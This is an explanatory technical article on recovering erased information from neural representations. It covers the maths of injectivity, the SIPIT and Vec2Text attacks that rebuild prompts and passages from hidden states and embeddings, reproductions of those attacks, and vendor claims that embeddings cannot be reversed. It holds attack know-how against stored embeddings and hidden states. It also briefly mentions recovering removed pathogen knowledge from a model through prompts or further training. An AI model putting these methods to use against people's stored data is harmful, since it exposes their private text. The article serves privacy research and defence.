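# Do sparse, nonlinear or discrete bottlenecks prevent the recovery of erased information?

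## What it means to erase information and to recover it

A neural network computes with numbers, so it can only use a text or an image that has been turned into a vector, which is a list of numbers. An input's representation is the vector or vectors that the network computes from it at some layer. Many companies store representations instead of the inputs, mainly for search, because a well-trained encoder (the network that computes the vector) gives texts with similar meanings vectors that are close together. A vector made for this purpose is usually called an embedding. Whether deleting the text and keeping only the embeddings protects privacy depends on what someone could work out from the embeddings.

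*Data privacy and protection* describes such an arrangement for CloudBees Smart Tests, a service that picks which software tests to run after a customer changes its code. The customer's build system sends source files to CloudBees, which passes them to OpenAI's embedding model text-embedding-3-small. CloudBees deletes the files, typically within seconds, and keeps the resulting vectors for as long as the customer has an account. It compares an embedding to a fingerprint, which does not contain the person who left it. CloudBees tells customers that the conversion from code to vector is "mathematically lossy" and that nobody can practically recover the original.

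Other organisations hold the same belief. As of May 2026, Cursor's *Privacy and Data Governance* told users of its code editor that stored vectors "can't be reverse-engineered back to source code". Defra, the British environment department, repeats this assurance in *Cursor*, its guidance on the editor for government developers. However, in a passage from its security page quoted by Willison (2025), Cursor acknowledged that reversal is possible in some cases, and that an intruder in its vector database could certainly learn things about customers' code.

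Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, attacked the model that CloudBees uses. They recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts and 9.8% of code snippets exactly, ignoring capitalization and stray whitespace. All of these strings were 60 to 80 characters long, whereas CloudBees embeds whole files, so neither rate applies to its customers. But the results refute the general argument that a lossy step makes every input unrecoverable.

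### What someone might want back

The most ambitious target is the whole input. In the notation of Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, an encoder φ maps a text x of n tokens (words or pieces of words) to a vector e = φ(x) of d numbers. An inversion attack is a procedure that goes the other way and reconstructs x from e. Morris and colleagues treat the task as a search for the text whose own embedding points most nearly in the direction of e:

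x̂ = arg max over x of cos(φ(x), e)

The cosine equals 1 when two vectors point the same way. Researchers then score the reconstruction x̂ by exact match or by how many words it shares with the original.

Recovering a single attribute is often enough, such as the author's gender, a diagnosis or the name of a client. The usual tool is a probe, a classifier trained on representations with known labels and then applied to new ones. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries, while a nonlinear probe, typically a small neural network, can combine them in more complicated ways. Either probe has found information about the attribute only if it beats the best guess one could make without the vector. If nine patients in ten lack the diagnosis, always answering "no" is right 90% of the time. Linear guardedness is defined by this comparison, as the condition that no linear predictor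 does better on a concept than a constant guess.

Recovering a text exactly also reveals every attribute the text states, but a defence that prevents exact recovery does not necessarily hide any particular attribute. Morris and colleagues inverted embeddings of clinical notes that had been cut to 32 tokens and given invented names in place of the real ones. They recovered 26% of the notes exactly and 89% of the full names, so counting only exact matches would have missed most of the leak.

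An adversary may also try to recover knowledge or behaviour that a developer has removed from a model, rather than information from a single input. Suppose a developer alters a model so that it stops answering questions about making a dangerous pathogen. The adversary succeeds if the model answers them correctly again, and may try unusual prompts, edits to its internal vectors or a little further training. A model can stop giving an answer while its internal vectors still encode it, so the lack of an answer is weak evidence that the knowledge has gone.

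In all these cases, erasure means changing a representation or a model so that nobody can read certain content from it any more. A designer can find the content and remove it, or can rely on a bottleneck, a layer meant to let through only part of the information in its input. CloudBees relies on an OpenAI encoder as a bottleneck, though OpenAI offers it for search and comparison, not for secrecy.

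### What the attacker holds

A statement that content is unrecoverable is incomplete until it names the attacker's resources. Four matter most.

- The stored vectors. Antipov (2026), in *Qdrant взломана. Хакеры захватили административный доступ к облаку*, reported that intruders had entered the cloud of the vector-database company Qdrant in late November 2026 and gained administrative access to part of it. Nobody has established that they took data from customers' clusters. Such clusters can also hold the original text beside the vectors, in which case a thief has nothing to invert.
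- Query access to the encoder. The attacker submits a guess, receives its embedding and sees how close it comes to the target.
- Sample pairs, meaning texts together with their embeddings, on which to train a model that maps vectors back to text. Anyone with query access can make as many as they can pay for.
- The encoder's weights, which allow unlimited private queries and also show how the vector shifts with each small change in the input.

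Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026), in *Embedding Inference Attack*, sort published reconstruction attacks by these resources, and every attack on their list needs either the encoder or some leaked pairs. TEIA trains a substitute on a small set of leaked pairs and never queries the encoder, while ZSInvert needs queries but no pairs or training. Inferring attributes requires even less. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translated vectors from an unknown encoder into another model's space without pairs or access to that encoder, and could then classify the underlying documents and infer attributes.

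Keeping the encoder's identity secret also gives little protection. Raelijohn and colleagues showed that an outsider can identify the encoder from a list of candidates by sending a search system odd queries and noting which documents it returns. CloudBees lacks even this protection because it names its model publicly, and OpenAI sells access to that model.

The attacker's knowledge of the defence matters as much as these holdings. An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and builds or trains the attack against it. Xiao (2026), in *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices*, studied a kind of document search that stores each page as about a thousand vectors, one per patch of the image. Inverting the raw vectors recovered 47% of the words. Shuffling the vectors cut this to about 8%, and so did pooling, which merges them. When Xiao used the pages rebuilt from shuffled vectors as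 search queries, only 3.8% of them ranked their source page first. That share rose to 93.5% after Xiao trained a model to put the vectors back in order. Inverting a pooled index remains an open problem.

### Absent, or present and hard to compute

An attack can fail because the information is not there, or because the attacker cannot get at it. Information theory separates the two. Let S be the secret, X the input and Z the representation computed from X. The mutual information I(S; Z) is the average number of bits by which seeing Z reduces one's uncertainty about S. The data-processing inequality holds that no computation on data can increase what the data reveal about something else:

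I(S; t(Z)) ≤ I(S; Z) ≤ I(S; X)

where t is any further processing, including any attack. If I(S; Z) is zero, no attacker learns anything about S from Z, however much computing power they have. But the sign is "at most", and equality is allowed. An injective map, one that never sends two different inputs to the same output, preserves every bit however tangled its output looks. So the inequality puts a ceiling on what a representation can reveal and gives no reason to think that a given layer has lost anything.

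Mutual information takes no account of effort. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make up for this by fixing a family V of predictors that the observer is able to run. The observer sees Z and assigns probabilities to the possible values of S, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true value. H_V(S | Z) is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in V achieves with Z in hand, and H_V(S | ∅) the lowest achievable without it. Usable information is the difference:

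I_V(Z → S) = H_V(S | ∅) − H_V(S | Z)

V-information equals ordinary mutual information when V, the set of allowed predictors, contains every possible predictor. If V contains only linear predictors, V-information measures roughly what a linear probe can find.

Encryption shows how much mutual information and usable information can differ. Xu and colleagues consider a message encrypted with RSA under a known public key. With unlimited computation, one could work out the plaintext from the ciphertext, so both have the same mutual information with any label. But the ciphertext contains almost no usable information for a family of ordinary language-processing functions, and decrypting it raises the usable information sharply. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) more carefully states that processing adds no new information and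 only makes existing information easier to use.

A neural network can produce a weaker version of the same effect by accident. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation that stores a property in a highly nonlinear form may have high mutual information with it but low usable information. A probe that fails on such a representation fails because of its own limits, not because the information is missing. Xu and colleagues found this problem in work on fairness, where developers train a representation against an adversary network until the adversary can no longer predict a sensitive attribute such as race or gender. On three standard datasets, the kind of network used as the adversary in training mostly could not predict the attribute from the representations, but other kinds could recover information about it.

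The difficulty of recovering information can protect it, as in cryptography, but someone has to design for that difficulty. Cryptographers build hash functions to be irreversible and have tested them for decades, while developers train embeddings to expose as much structure as possible. In *How Harvey Secures Embeddings at Scale*, Hussain (2026) uses this difference to explain why Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers, protects embeddings as it does the documents they came from.

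### Counting the codes

One argument for erasure holds against every attacker, and it needs only counting. Capacity is the number of bits a code can carry, and B bits allow at most 2^B different codes. Suppose the input is one of M equally likely possibilities and the attacker sees only its code. For each code the attacker settles on one guess, so there are at most 2^B inputs on which the guess can ever be right. The chance of guessing correctly is therefore at most

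2^B / M

Choosing guesses at random cannot beat the limit, because a random strategy is an average over fixed strategies, each of which obeys it. Having the weights, sample pairs or unlimited computing time does not help either.

There are 32,000^32 possible passages of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, so identifying one takes at most about 479 bits (32 × log₂ 32,000, where log₂ 32,000 is about 14.97). If the passage is uniformly random and the code has 100 bits, no present or future attack can recover the passage from the code with probability greater than about 2^−379, or roughly one in 10^114.

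Real embeddings have far more room than this. In The Gradient's *Do text embeddings perfectly encode text?*, Jack Morris counts 24,576 bits in a vector of 768 numbers at 32 bits each, about fifty times what the random passage needs. The model in the CloudBees case returns 1,536 numbers, or 49,152 bits at the same precision, which is enough in principle for about 3,300 random tokens. Limited capacity forces a loss only beyond that length, and the limit is higher for source code, which is far more predictable than random tokens. An encoder may waste most of its capacity, though, so the bit count doesn't show how much information it actually kept.

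The limit depends on the assumption that all messages are equally likely. If a service handles only a million standard messages and the attacker has the list, 20 bits are enough to tell them apart, and the 100-bit code that defeated the attacker above protects nothing. Small secrets are the hardest to protect this way. For a yes-or-no attribute, M is 2, so even a one-bit code gives 2^1/2 = 1, and the limit permits certain success. A bottleneck narrow enough to make the text of a medical record unrecoverable can still have room for the diagnosis. Shrinking the code can't protect a one-bit secret unless the code stores nothing, so a designer has to control what the code depends on, for instance by adding calibrated noise, as differential privacy does.

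### Three intuitions

Designers who trust a bottleneck usually have one of three reasons, each based on something true. The most general is that nonlinear maps lose information. Morris argues in the same article that a network cannot keep everything if it repeatedly applies the common ReLU function, which sets every negative number to zero. He also reports that his experiments never found a collision, which is two different texts with exactly the same embedding. The two points are compatible because a function can merge countless points in the space of all vectors and still keep apart the comparatively few that real texts produce.

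A sparse code carries information in which features are active, as well as in their values. A sparse autoencoder, for example, rewrites an activation (the vector inside a network at some layer) as a few active features out of a long list and sets the rest to zero. Having few active features therefore does not by itself mean that much of the input has been lost.

Rounding a representation can leave enough bits to encode the original text, even though rounding any single number is irreversible. Once 3.14 has become 3, the decimals can't be recovered from the 3 alone. But keeping only the sign of each entry in a 1,536-entry representation still leaves a code of 1,536 bits, more than three times what the random 32-token passage requires.

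## Recovering prompts from the hidden states of nonlinear networks

ReLU is only one of several operations in a language model that send different vectors to the same output. Most chatbots run on a decoder-only transformer, a network that reads text from left to right and computes one vector for every token at every layer. Researchers call these vectors hidden states. Inside each layer the model applies LayerNorm, which rescales a vector x:

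LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the entries of x, ε is a small positive constant, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Subtracting the mean makes (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) identical, so nobody can tell from the output which one was the input.

Attention and GELU can both give the same output for different inputs, which is a reason to doubt that a prompt survives dozens of layers intact. Attention, the operation that moves information between positions, takes weighted averages of vectors, and many sets of vectors share an average. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, dips slightly below zero as its input becomes negative and then rises back towards zero, so pairs of different negative numbers give the same output.

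*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that hidden states almost always preserve the prompt despite all of this. LayerNorm merges some vectors, but a language model's input is text, split into tokens from a fixed vocabulary V, up to some maximum length K, so the number of possible prompts is enormous but finite. As with ReLU and text embeddings, information is lost only if the function merges inputs that actually occur. For example, squaring sends 3 and −3 to the same number, but it loses nothing if the only possible inputs are 1, 2 and 5. A language model therefore loses a prompt only if another possible prompt produces exactly the same hidden state, which is a vector with hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

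The theorem is about hidden states, not answers. Many prompts lead to the same answer, for instance when they all ask for a yes or a no. According to a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Language models are injective and hence invertible*, thousands of people on X posted ChatGPT screenshots that supposedly disproved the result. Two prompts that both produce "yes" don't disprove it, because the hidden states from which the model computed that word can still differ.

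### How the proof works

A model with parameters θ maps a prompt s to r(s; θ), the last layer's hidden state at the prompt's last token. The theorem applies when a developer draws the initial parameters at random from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, and then trains the model for any finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Under these conditions, with probability one, r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ) for every pair of different prompts s and s′ of up to K tokens.

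The proof holds two prompts fixed and varies the model. It relies on a property called real-analyticity: near every point, the function equals a convergent power series. Polynomials and exponentials have this property, and adding, multiplying or composing real-analytic functions gives another one. So does dividing by one that is never zero. Nikolaou and colleagues check the parts of a transformer one by one. The constant ε keeps LayerNorm's denominator above zero, attention consists of exponentials, products and a division, and GELU is real-analytic too. The last hidden state is therefore a real-analytic function of the parameters, and so is the squared distance between the states of the two prompts:

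h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, meaning a set with no volume. For example, x² + y² − 1 is zero on a circle, and a circle has no area. A random draw from a continuous distribution hits such a set with probability zero. To show that h is not zero everywhere, one needs a single setting of the parameters that separates the two prompts, and Nikolaou and colleagues build one for each possible case:

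- If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, they switch off all the layers, so that the last state is just the token's embedding plus a vector for its position. Choosing different vectors for the two prompts separates them.
- If the prompts differ only earlier, they set one attention head so that the last position looks almost entirely at the first place where the prompts differ. It copies information about the token there into the last state.

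For any one pair of prompts, a randomly initialized model produces a collision with probability zero. There are finitely many pairs, so the probability that any of them collide is also zero.

Training could in principle spoil this by steering the parameters into the collision set. One step of gradient descent on a loss L with step size η is the map φ(θ) = θ − η∇L(θ). The determinant of its matrix of derivatives measures how much the step stretches or squeezes volume around θ, and a step can flatten a region only where this determinant is zero. The determinant is again real-analytic, so one nonzero value is enough to confine its zeros to a set of measure zero. Nikolaou and colleagues evaluate it with all parameters set to zero, and their result for the second derivatives there makes the determinant

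(1 − η²‖w‖²)^d

where d is the width of the hidden states and w is the difference between a uniform guess over the vocabulary and the training target. The length of w is always below 1, so a step size below 1 keeps the determinant positive. A gradient step can bend and stretch the distribution of parameters, but it can't press a region with volume onto a set without any. The parameters still have a continuous distribution after every step, and they still miss the collision set with probability one. The argument also covers training on random batches of data.

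Earlier work by Sutter and colleagues established a weaker result, which covered only untrained models and used the states at all positions. Nikolaou and colleagues show that the last state alone identifies the whole prompt, and that this remains true after training.

### What the theorem leaves open

The guarantee covers parameters drawn at random and then trained smoothly, not parameters that someone has chosen. If a developer gives two tokens the same embedding, the model cannot distinguish prompts that differ only in which of the two they contain. A developer can also make prompts that differ only at two positions indistinguishable by giving those positions equal vectors and tuning the other weights to suppress any other trace of order. A designer could use shared embeddings to truly erase information. For example, if a hundred single-token first names share one embedding, no later layer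 can recover which of them the user typed.

The proof also needs every step to be real-analytic, and ReLU has a corner at zero. A network with one parameter θ that computes max(0, θx) sends both x = 1 and x = 2 to zero for every negative θ, so collisions occur on half the parameter line. A transformer adds each layer's input back to its output, so information can bypass the ReLU. The example therefore shows only that the proof cannot rule out ReLU transformers merging prompts, and the blog post's claim that such models will not be injective is too strong. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) suggests that a related argument would work for ReLU but does not develop it. The gap matters little for current language models, since Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed the activation functions in use and found them all real-analytic.

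Finite precision is a more serious problem. Computers store each parameter with a limited number of digits, so every trained model belongs to a finite set of possible parameter values, which has measure zero. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out the possibility that every real model is in the exceptional set. Von Strauss acknowledges that the result describes idealized models whose parameters are real numbers, and that it doesn't cover common practices such as clipping gradients or training in low precision. Experiments are needed to determine whether real models behave like the idealized ones.

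Even in the ideal case, the theorem sets no minimum distance between two states. It would still hold if they were 10^−300 apart, but ordinary rounding would make them identical.

### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues therefore looked for collisions in trained models. They drew 100,000 prompts from four public datasets of text and code, computed the state at the last token of each, and compared every pair, about 5 billion in all. They counted two states as colliding if they lay within 10^−6 of each other. No pair did, in any model or layer. For four of the models, the smallest distances among all the pairs were:

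| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, as acknowledged in the blog post, but the distance between the closest pair in the table is about a thousand times the threshold, so a different choice would hardly have changed the outcome. The growth in distance with depth calls for more caution, because hidden states get longer as they pass through the layers, which pushes all of them apart. Von Strauss found that the distances stay roughly level across layers when divided by the average length of the states.

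Random prompts rarely resemble one another, so Nikolaou and colleagues ran a harder test on GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B. They took the ten prompts whose last states were closest to those of other prompts, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the resulting states. Again they found no collisions. They report comparing more than 343 billion pairs per model, which matches ten times the 34 billion pairs of tokens in Gemma's vocabulary. GPT-2 has about a fifth as many tokens, so its total must be smaller.

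Both searches covered only a tiny fraction of possible prompts, since GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 prompts of 20 tokens. They also provide little evidence about long prompts that differ in one early word, because the first search compared mostly unrelated texts and the second varied only the final token. They do rule out that LayerNorm and attention routinely merge prompts. If one pair in a hundred million collided, the first search should have found about fifty collisions.

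Von Strauss separately tested Llama 3 and Qwen models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 film reviews and web texts. No layer produced a collision, defined as two states that were identical bit for bit. The models ran in bf16, a 16-bit number format that keeps two to three significant decimal digits. This low precision makes ties more likely, so finding none is better evidence about deployed models than the same result at higher precision would be. Rounding the stored states to 4 bits did create collisions. Pairs of states within 0.01 of each other occurred only in the early layers.

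To measure how much disturbance the states can take, von Strauss defines the separation margin of a model F on a set of prompts as the smallest distance between any two of their states:

m(F) = min ‖F(s) − F(s′)‖ over all s ≠ s′

If every hidden state moves by less than half the margin, no two prompts in the set can end up with the same state. Half the margin is the limit because a disturbance of that size can move the two closest states to the midpoint between them.

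The margin takes no account of how different the prompts were to begin with. For that, von Strauss uses a co-Lipschitz constant, the smallest ratio of the distance between two states to the number of positions at which their prompts differ:

α(F) = min ‖F(s) − F(s′)‖ / (number of differing tokens)

A small constant means that some edits to the prompt barely change the state. In a small GPT-2 that von Strauss trained from scratch, the margin stayed near 0.2 and the constant near 0.002 throughout training, both as fractions of the average length of a state. This fits the theorem that training does not push the states of different prompts together.

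Von Strauss reports the first percentile of the distances and ratios, not the minimum, so some prompts have closer neighbours than the published margin suggests, and half of that margin is not a guaranteed safe radius. The constant also tends to fall as prompts get longer, which von Strauss interprets as longer prompts being squeezed closer together. Part of the fall may come from the definition, which divides the distance between two texts' states by the number of positions where the texts differ. The estimates use random pairs of texts, and two unrelated 512-token texts differ at almost every position, so the distance is divided by nearly 512 even if the states are as far apart as those of shorter texts. Von Strauss did not test whether a smaller margin or constant makes an inversion attack less likely to succeed.

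### Rebuilding the prompt token by token

Injectivity means that only one prompt fits the states, but it doesn't provide a way to find that prompt, and trying all 10^94 is infeasible. SIPIT, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues, avoids this search by using the fact that, in a decoder-only model, the state at position t depends only on the first t tokens. An attacker who has the model's weights and the states at every position of some layer can therefore recover the tokens one at a time.

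Nikolaou and colleagues illustrate this with a vocabulary of three tokens, a, b and c, and the secret prompt ⟨a, b⟩. As an invented numerical example, suppose each hidden state is a single number and the attacker has stolen the states 0.7 and 0.5.

1. The attacker runs the model on each token alone and gets 0.7 for a, 0.2 for b and −0.4 for c. Only a matches the first stolen state, so the prompt begins with a.
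2. The attacker keeps a and tries each token after it. The states at the second position are 0.1 for ⟨a, a⟩, 0.5 for ⟨a, b⟩ and 0.9 for ⟨a, c⟩. Only ⟨a, b⟩ matches the second stolen state.
3. No stolen states remain, so the prompt is ⟨a, b⟩.

SIPIT needs at most T|V| trials to recover a prompt of T tokens, where |V| is the vocabulary size. In the example, that is six trials, compared with nine possible two-token prompts. The difference grows quickly with prompt length. For 20 tokens in GPT-2, the limit is about a million trials.

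The stolen states need not be exact. After a given beginning π, let Δ be the smallest distance between the states that any two different next tokens would produce:

Δ = min ‖h(π, v) − h(π, v′)‖ over all v ≠ v′

If noise moves the stolen state by less than Δ/2, the true token's state is still closer to it than any other token's state. In the example, Δ is 0.4 at the second position, so SIPIT can tolerate any error below 0.2. It would still identify b if the stolen value were 0.65 instead of 0.5. The guarantee requires the noise to stay below the limit at every position, because each step depends on the tokens already recovered.

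In practice the attacker seldom has to try most of the vocabulary. SIPIT tests the most promising tokens first, using gradients, which indicate how the state would change if the input embedding moved slightly. Nikolaou and colleagues tried it on GPT-2 Small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens, 90% of them meaningful sentences and the rest random tokens. It recovered every prompt in full, in 28 seconds on average. Testing candidates in random order also recovered every prompt but took about 3,890 seconds. HardPrompts, an earlier method that uses gradients to find approximate prompts, took over 6,000 seconds and recovered none. For prompts of 20 to 200 tokens, SIPIT took only slightly longer when the states came from deeper layers, so depth gave little protection. SIPIT also worked on models with weights rounded to 4 bits.

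An attacker might get states at every position from a leaked cache of a model's intermediate results, a service that splits a model between several machines, or an interface that exposes the model's internal vectors. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that operators who store or transmit such states should have the same data-protection duties as if they held the prompts. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) extends this argument to any system that caches, logs, quantizes or transmits hidden states, and says such a system handles "a functionally lossless copy of the user's input". SIPIT supports this description for exact states at every position of a known model. The theorem does not cover quantization, however, which can give different prompts the same states if it is coarse enough.

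### When the search fails but the information is there

In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) ran the released SIPIT code on 100 web prompts of ten tokens each. The code recovered all 100 prompts from the last-layer states of GPT-2 Small, at 0.65 seconds per token. This independently confirms the original result on different text.

They compared SIPIT with their own search, which also works through the prompt one position at a time. Their search starts with an arbitrary vector in place of the unknown token's embedding and uses gradient descent to adjust it until the model's state is close to the stolen one. It then tests the real tokens in order of their distance from that vector and picks the first that reproduces the stolen state. SIPIT instead tests a real token at every step and stops as soon as one reproduces the stolen state.

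On the same 100 prompts, this method recovered 73% exactly with up to 1,000 steps per token and 2,000 candidates, and 96% with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. Larger batches gave 66.9% and 97.5%. A setting that used less compute, with 600 steps and 100 candidates, recovered only 35% of web prompts and 10% of Wikipedia prompts. The search explains these differences, since the theorem and the collision tests both indicate that the states identify the prompt, and SIPIT recovered every prompt from the same kind of states in the test on web text. Someone who tested GPT-2 with only the last setting might have wrongly concluded that 90% of Wikipedia prompts can't be recovered from its hidden states.

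The attack also failed most often on the least sensitive tokens, namely commas and common words such as "the", "and" and "of". Their embeddings have many close neighbours, so a small error can produce the wrong token. Names, technical terms and digits have more distinctive embeddings, and the attack recovered them almost perfectly. The exact-match rate of 73% therefore understates the risk to a password or an account number.

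The attacker can also check whether the attack worked by running the model on the recovered tokens and comparing the resulting hidden states with the stolen ones. The total error is around 10^−11 if the prompt is right, and about ten orders of magnitude larger by the end of a prompt with a mistake. Słowikowski and Majewski tested only GPT-2 Small and ten-token English prompts, and they did not evaluate any defences.

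### Altering the states before sending them

When a user's device runs the first part of a model and a server runs the rest, the server receives hidden states instead of text. One kind of defence adds a small learned change δ(h) to each state h before it leaves the device. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (2026) proves that such a change removes no information if it varies slowly enough. Suppose that the changes to any two states never differ by more than L times the distance between the states, with L below 1. Then the altered states φ(h) = h + δ(h) satisfy

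‖φ(h₁) − φ(h₂)‖ ≥ (1 − L) ‖h₁ − h₂‖

Different states stay different after the alteration, so their mutual information with the prompt does not fall. An attack built for the original states may fail on the altered ones, but an adaptive attacker who knows δ can account for it. The proof does not cover random noise or drastic changes such as δ(h) = −h, which turns every state into zero.

The defence proposed in the same paper replaces each state with a much shorter vector. The stated reason is that this compression is many-to-one and therefore lowers the mutual information, which repeats the mistake about LayerNorm. Any continuous map to fewer dimensions merges some vectors, but the prompts produce only finitely many states. In exact arithmetic, even projecting these states onto a randomly chosen line keeps them all distinct with probability one. The shorter vector may well make prompts harder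 to recover, but it lowers the mutual information only if it merges the states of different prompts, and (as the random line shows) having fewer dimensions doesn't imply that it does.

### Only the last state

SIPIT fails if the attacker has only the final state. That state identifies the prompt in principle, but the attacker can't confirm the first token before guessing the second. To check a guess exactly, the attacker must run the model on a complete prompt, and the number of possible prompts grows exponentially with length. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for this case to future work.

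In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to convert the last state into several artificial token embeddings, from which a second language model generates an approximate reconstruction of the text. They trained the network on 640,000 Wikipedia passages paired with their states and tested it on 1,000 new passages of 16 tokens. The reconstructions scored 0.64 for states from Gemma-7B, 0.55 for Mistral-7B and 0.48 for Llama-3.1-8B on a measure of single-word overlap that runs from 0 to 1. They usually kept the topic even when the wording was wrong. On longer passages, the method recovered a smaller share of the tokens but still preserved much of the meaning.

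Zhao and colleagues attribute this decline to an information bottleneck in the last state. Lack of capacity is an unlikely cause at these lengths, because sixteen tokens from Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary need at most about 272 bits, and its last state holds 65,536 bits (4,096 numbers of 16 bits each). The scores are a lower bound on what the last state reveals, because they measure only what one trained decoder can extract. They rose steadily as Zhao and colleagues increased the training set from 10,000 to 640,000 passages, although the gains had begun to shrink by the end.

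## Recovering text from a single embedding vector

A search index usually keeps one vector for a whole passage. The encoder computes a vector for every token and then pools them, either by averaging them or by keeping only the vector of a special token at the start of the text. SIPIT can't recover text from a pooled vector, because no part of that vector depends on the first token alone. But embeddings are meant to give similar texts nearby vectors, so an attacker can learn even from a wrong guess. The closer the guess's embedding is to the stolen one, the more the guess probably resembles the original text.

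### Guessing, embedding and correcting

Vec2Text, the attack that Morris and colleagues published in 2023, exploits this feedback with two networks, both built on the small language model T5-base. The first, the inverter, writes a text from the stolen vector alone. Morris and colleagues trained it on 5 million Wikipedia passages and their embeddings. The second, the corrector, improves the guess. In each round the attacker embeds the current guess x⁽ᵗ⁾ to get ê⁽ᵗ⁾ = φ(x⁽ᵗ⁾). The corrector receives the stolen embedding e, the guess's embedding ê⁽ᵗ⁾, the difference e − ê⁽ᵗ⁾ and the words of the guess, and produces the next guess from the distribution

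p(x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ | e, x⁽ᵗ⁾, ê⁽ᵗ⁾)

T5 expects a sequence of vectors, so a small network expands each of the three embeddings into 16 vectors, which go before the guess's token embeddings. The corrector trains on the inverter's incorrect guesses, each paired with the correct text, and learns which changes in wording remove which differences between embeddings.

Morris and colleagues show the attack at work on a sentence about Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist born in Ebingen on 25 August 1954:

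1. The first guess has the right name and country, but the wrong birthplace (Erlangen) and date (11 August 1974), and it mentions only "an artist". Its cosine with the stolen embedding is 0.85.
2. The second guess has the right profession and year, though the day and the town are still wrong. The cosine is 0.99.
3. The third guess lacks only a comma.
4. The fourth is exact, and the cosine is 1.00.

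A cosine of 1 tells the attacker to stop, since collisions seem not to occur in practice.

Beam search makes the attack much stronger. The attacker keeps the eight best guesses instead of one, generates eight corrections of each, embeds all 64 and keeps the eight closest to the target. Morris and colleagues tested this on 32-token Wikipedia passages embedded with GTR-base, an open encoder that returns 768 numbers. The inverter alone recovered none of the passages exactly, although most were recoverable. Fifty rounds of correction recovered 40.6% exactly, and fifty rounds with beam search recovered 92.0%.

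Most of the improvement comes from querying the encoder. In a separate comparison without beam search, a corrector given the embedding of each guess recovered 52.0% of passages after 50 rounds, while one without it recovered 4.2%. The quality of the first guess hardly matters. The attack recovered 50.0% of passages in 20 rounds when it started from random tokens, and 51.6% when it started from the inverter's guess.

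### Reproductions, longer texts and passwords

Two groups have repeated the 32-token experiment. Zhuang, Koopman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Threat of Vec2Text to Dense Retrieval Systems*, found that 50.7% of the original test passages also appeared in the training data. Removing these duplicates lowered the released model's exact-match rate only from 94.4% to 92.2%. They also fixed an error in how the original code computed GTR's embeddings, and a model they then trained themselves reached 90.1%. Seputis and Langerak (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, ran the released weights on the original kind of test set and got 94.0%.

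Longer texts are recovered exactly far less often. Morris and colleagues recovered 8.0% of web passages exactly, and Seputis and Langerak recovered 8.1%, using passages of about 81 tokens embedded with OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002. The reconstructions still shared most of their words with the originals, scoring 84 out of 100 on word overlap in both studies.

This encoder returns 1,536 numbers, which have space for far more than 81 tokens, so the collapse doesn't show that the embedding has run out of room. A failed reproduction by Seputis and Langerak also shows how much recovery depends on the attacker. Morris and colleagues recovered 60.9% of 32-token passages with a model trained for that length. They never released that model, so Seputis and Langerak had to use the one trained on texts of up to 128 tokens, which recovered 4.8%. Both tests used the same encoder and the same source of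 passages.

Vec2Text also does worse on kinds of text it did not see in training. Seputis and Langerak measured this with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many short word sequences two texts share. On short questions from Quora they nearly matched the result of Morris and colleagues (95.1 against 95.5), but on biomedical articles they got 8.6 instead of 22.8. They suspect that Morris and colleagues used unreleased versions of the model for some of these tests, and samples as small as 90 texts. Anyone using the public weights should expect the lower figures.

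Passwords are a harder test because they have little meaning for an encoder to capture. Seputis and Langerak embedded 3,000 passwords from a 2015 leak. The attack on text-embedding-ada-002 recovered 36% of the easy ones (such as "sandy13"), 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones. The attack on GTR-base recovered none, but an attacker with query access to the encoder could still identify common passwords without an inversion model, by embedding a list of them and looking for the closest match.

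### Fewer pairs, fewer queries

For each encoder, Vec2Text needs millions of texts with their embeddings, and it must query the encoder repeatedly during the attack. This is cheap for a commercial encoder. Morris and colleagues calculated that embedding 5 million documents of 70 tokens cost $35 at OpenAI's 2023 prices, and their slowest model took about two days to train on four GPUs. These requirements are a serious obstacle only when outsiders can't query the encoder freely, and later attacks have reduced one or the other.

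*Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024) introduced TEIA, whose substitute encoder makes queries unnecessary. The attacker adds outside texts to the leaked pairs to train the decoder. Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, use even fewer leaked pairs by separating the decoding from the leak. The attacker first trains a decoder on 150,000 public texts, embedded with an encoder of the attacker's own. The leaked pairs serve only to find a matrix W that translates the victim's embeddings into the attacker's space. If the rows of E_V are the victim's embeddings of the leaked texts and the rows of E_A are the attacker's embeddings of the same texts, the least-squares solution is

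W = (E_Vᵀ E_V)⁻¹ E_Vᵀ E_A

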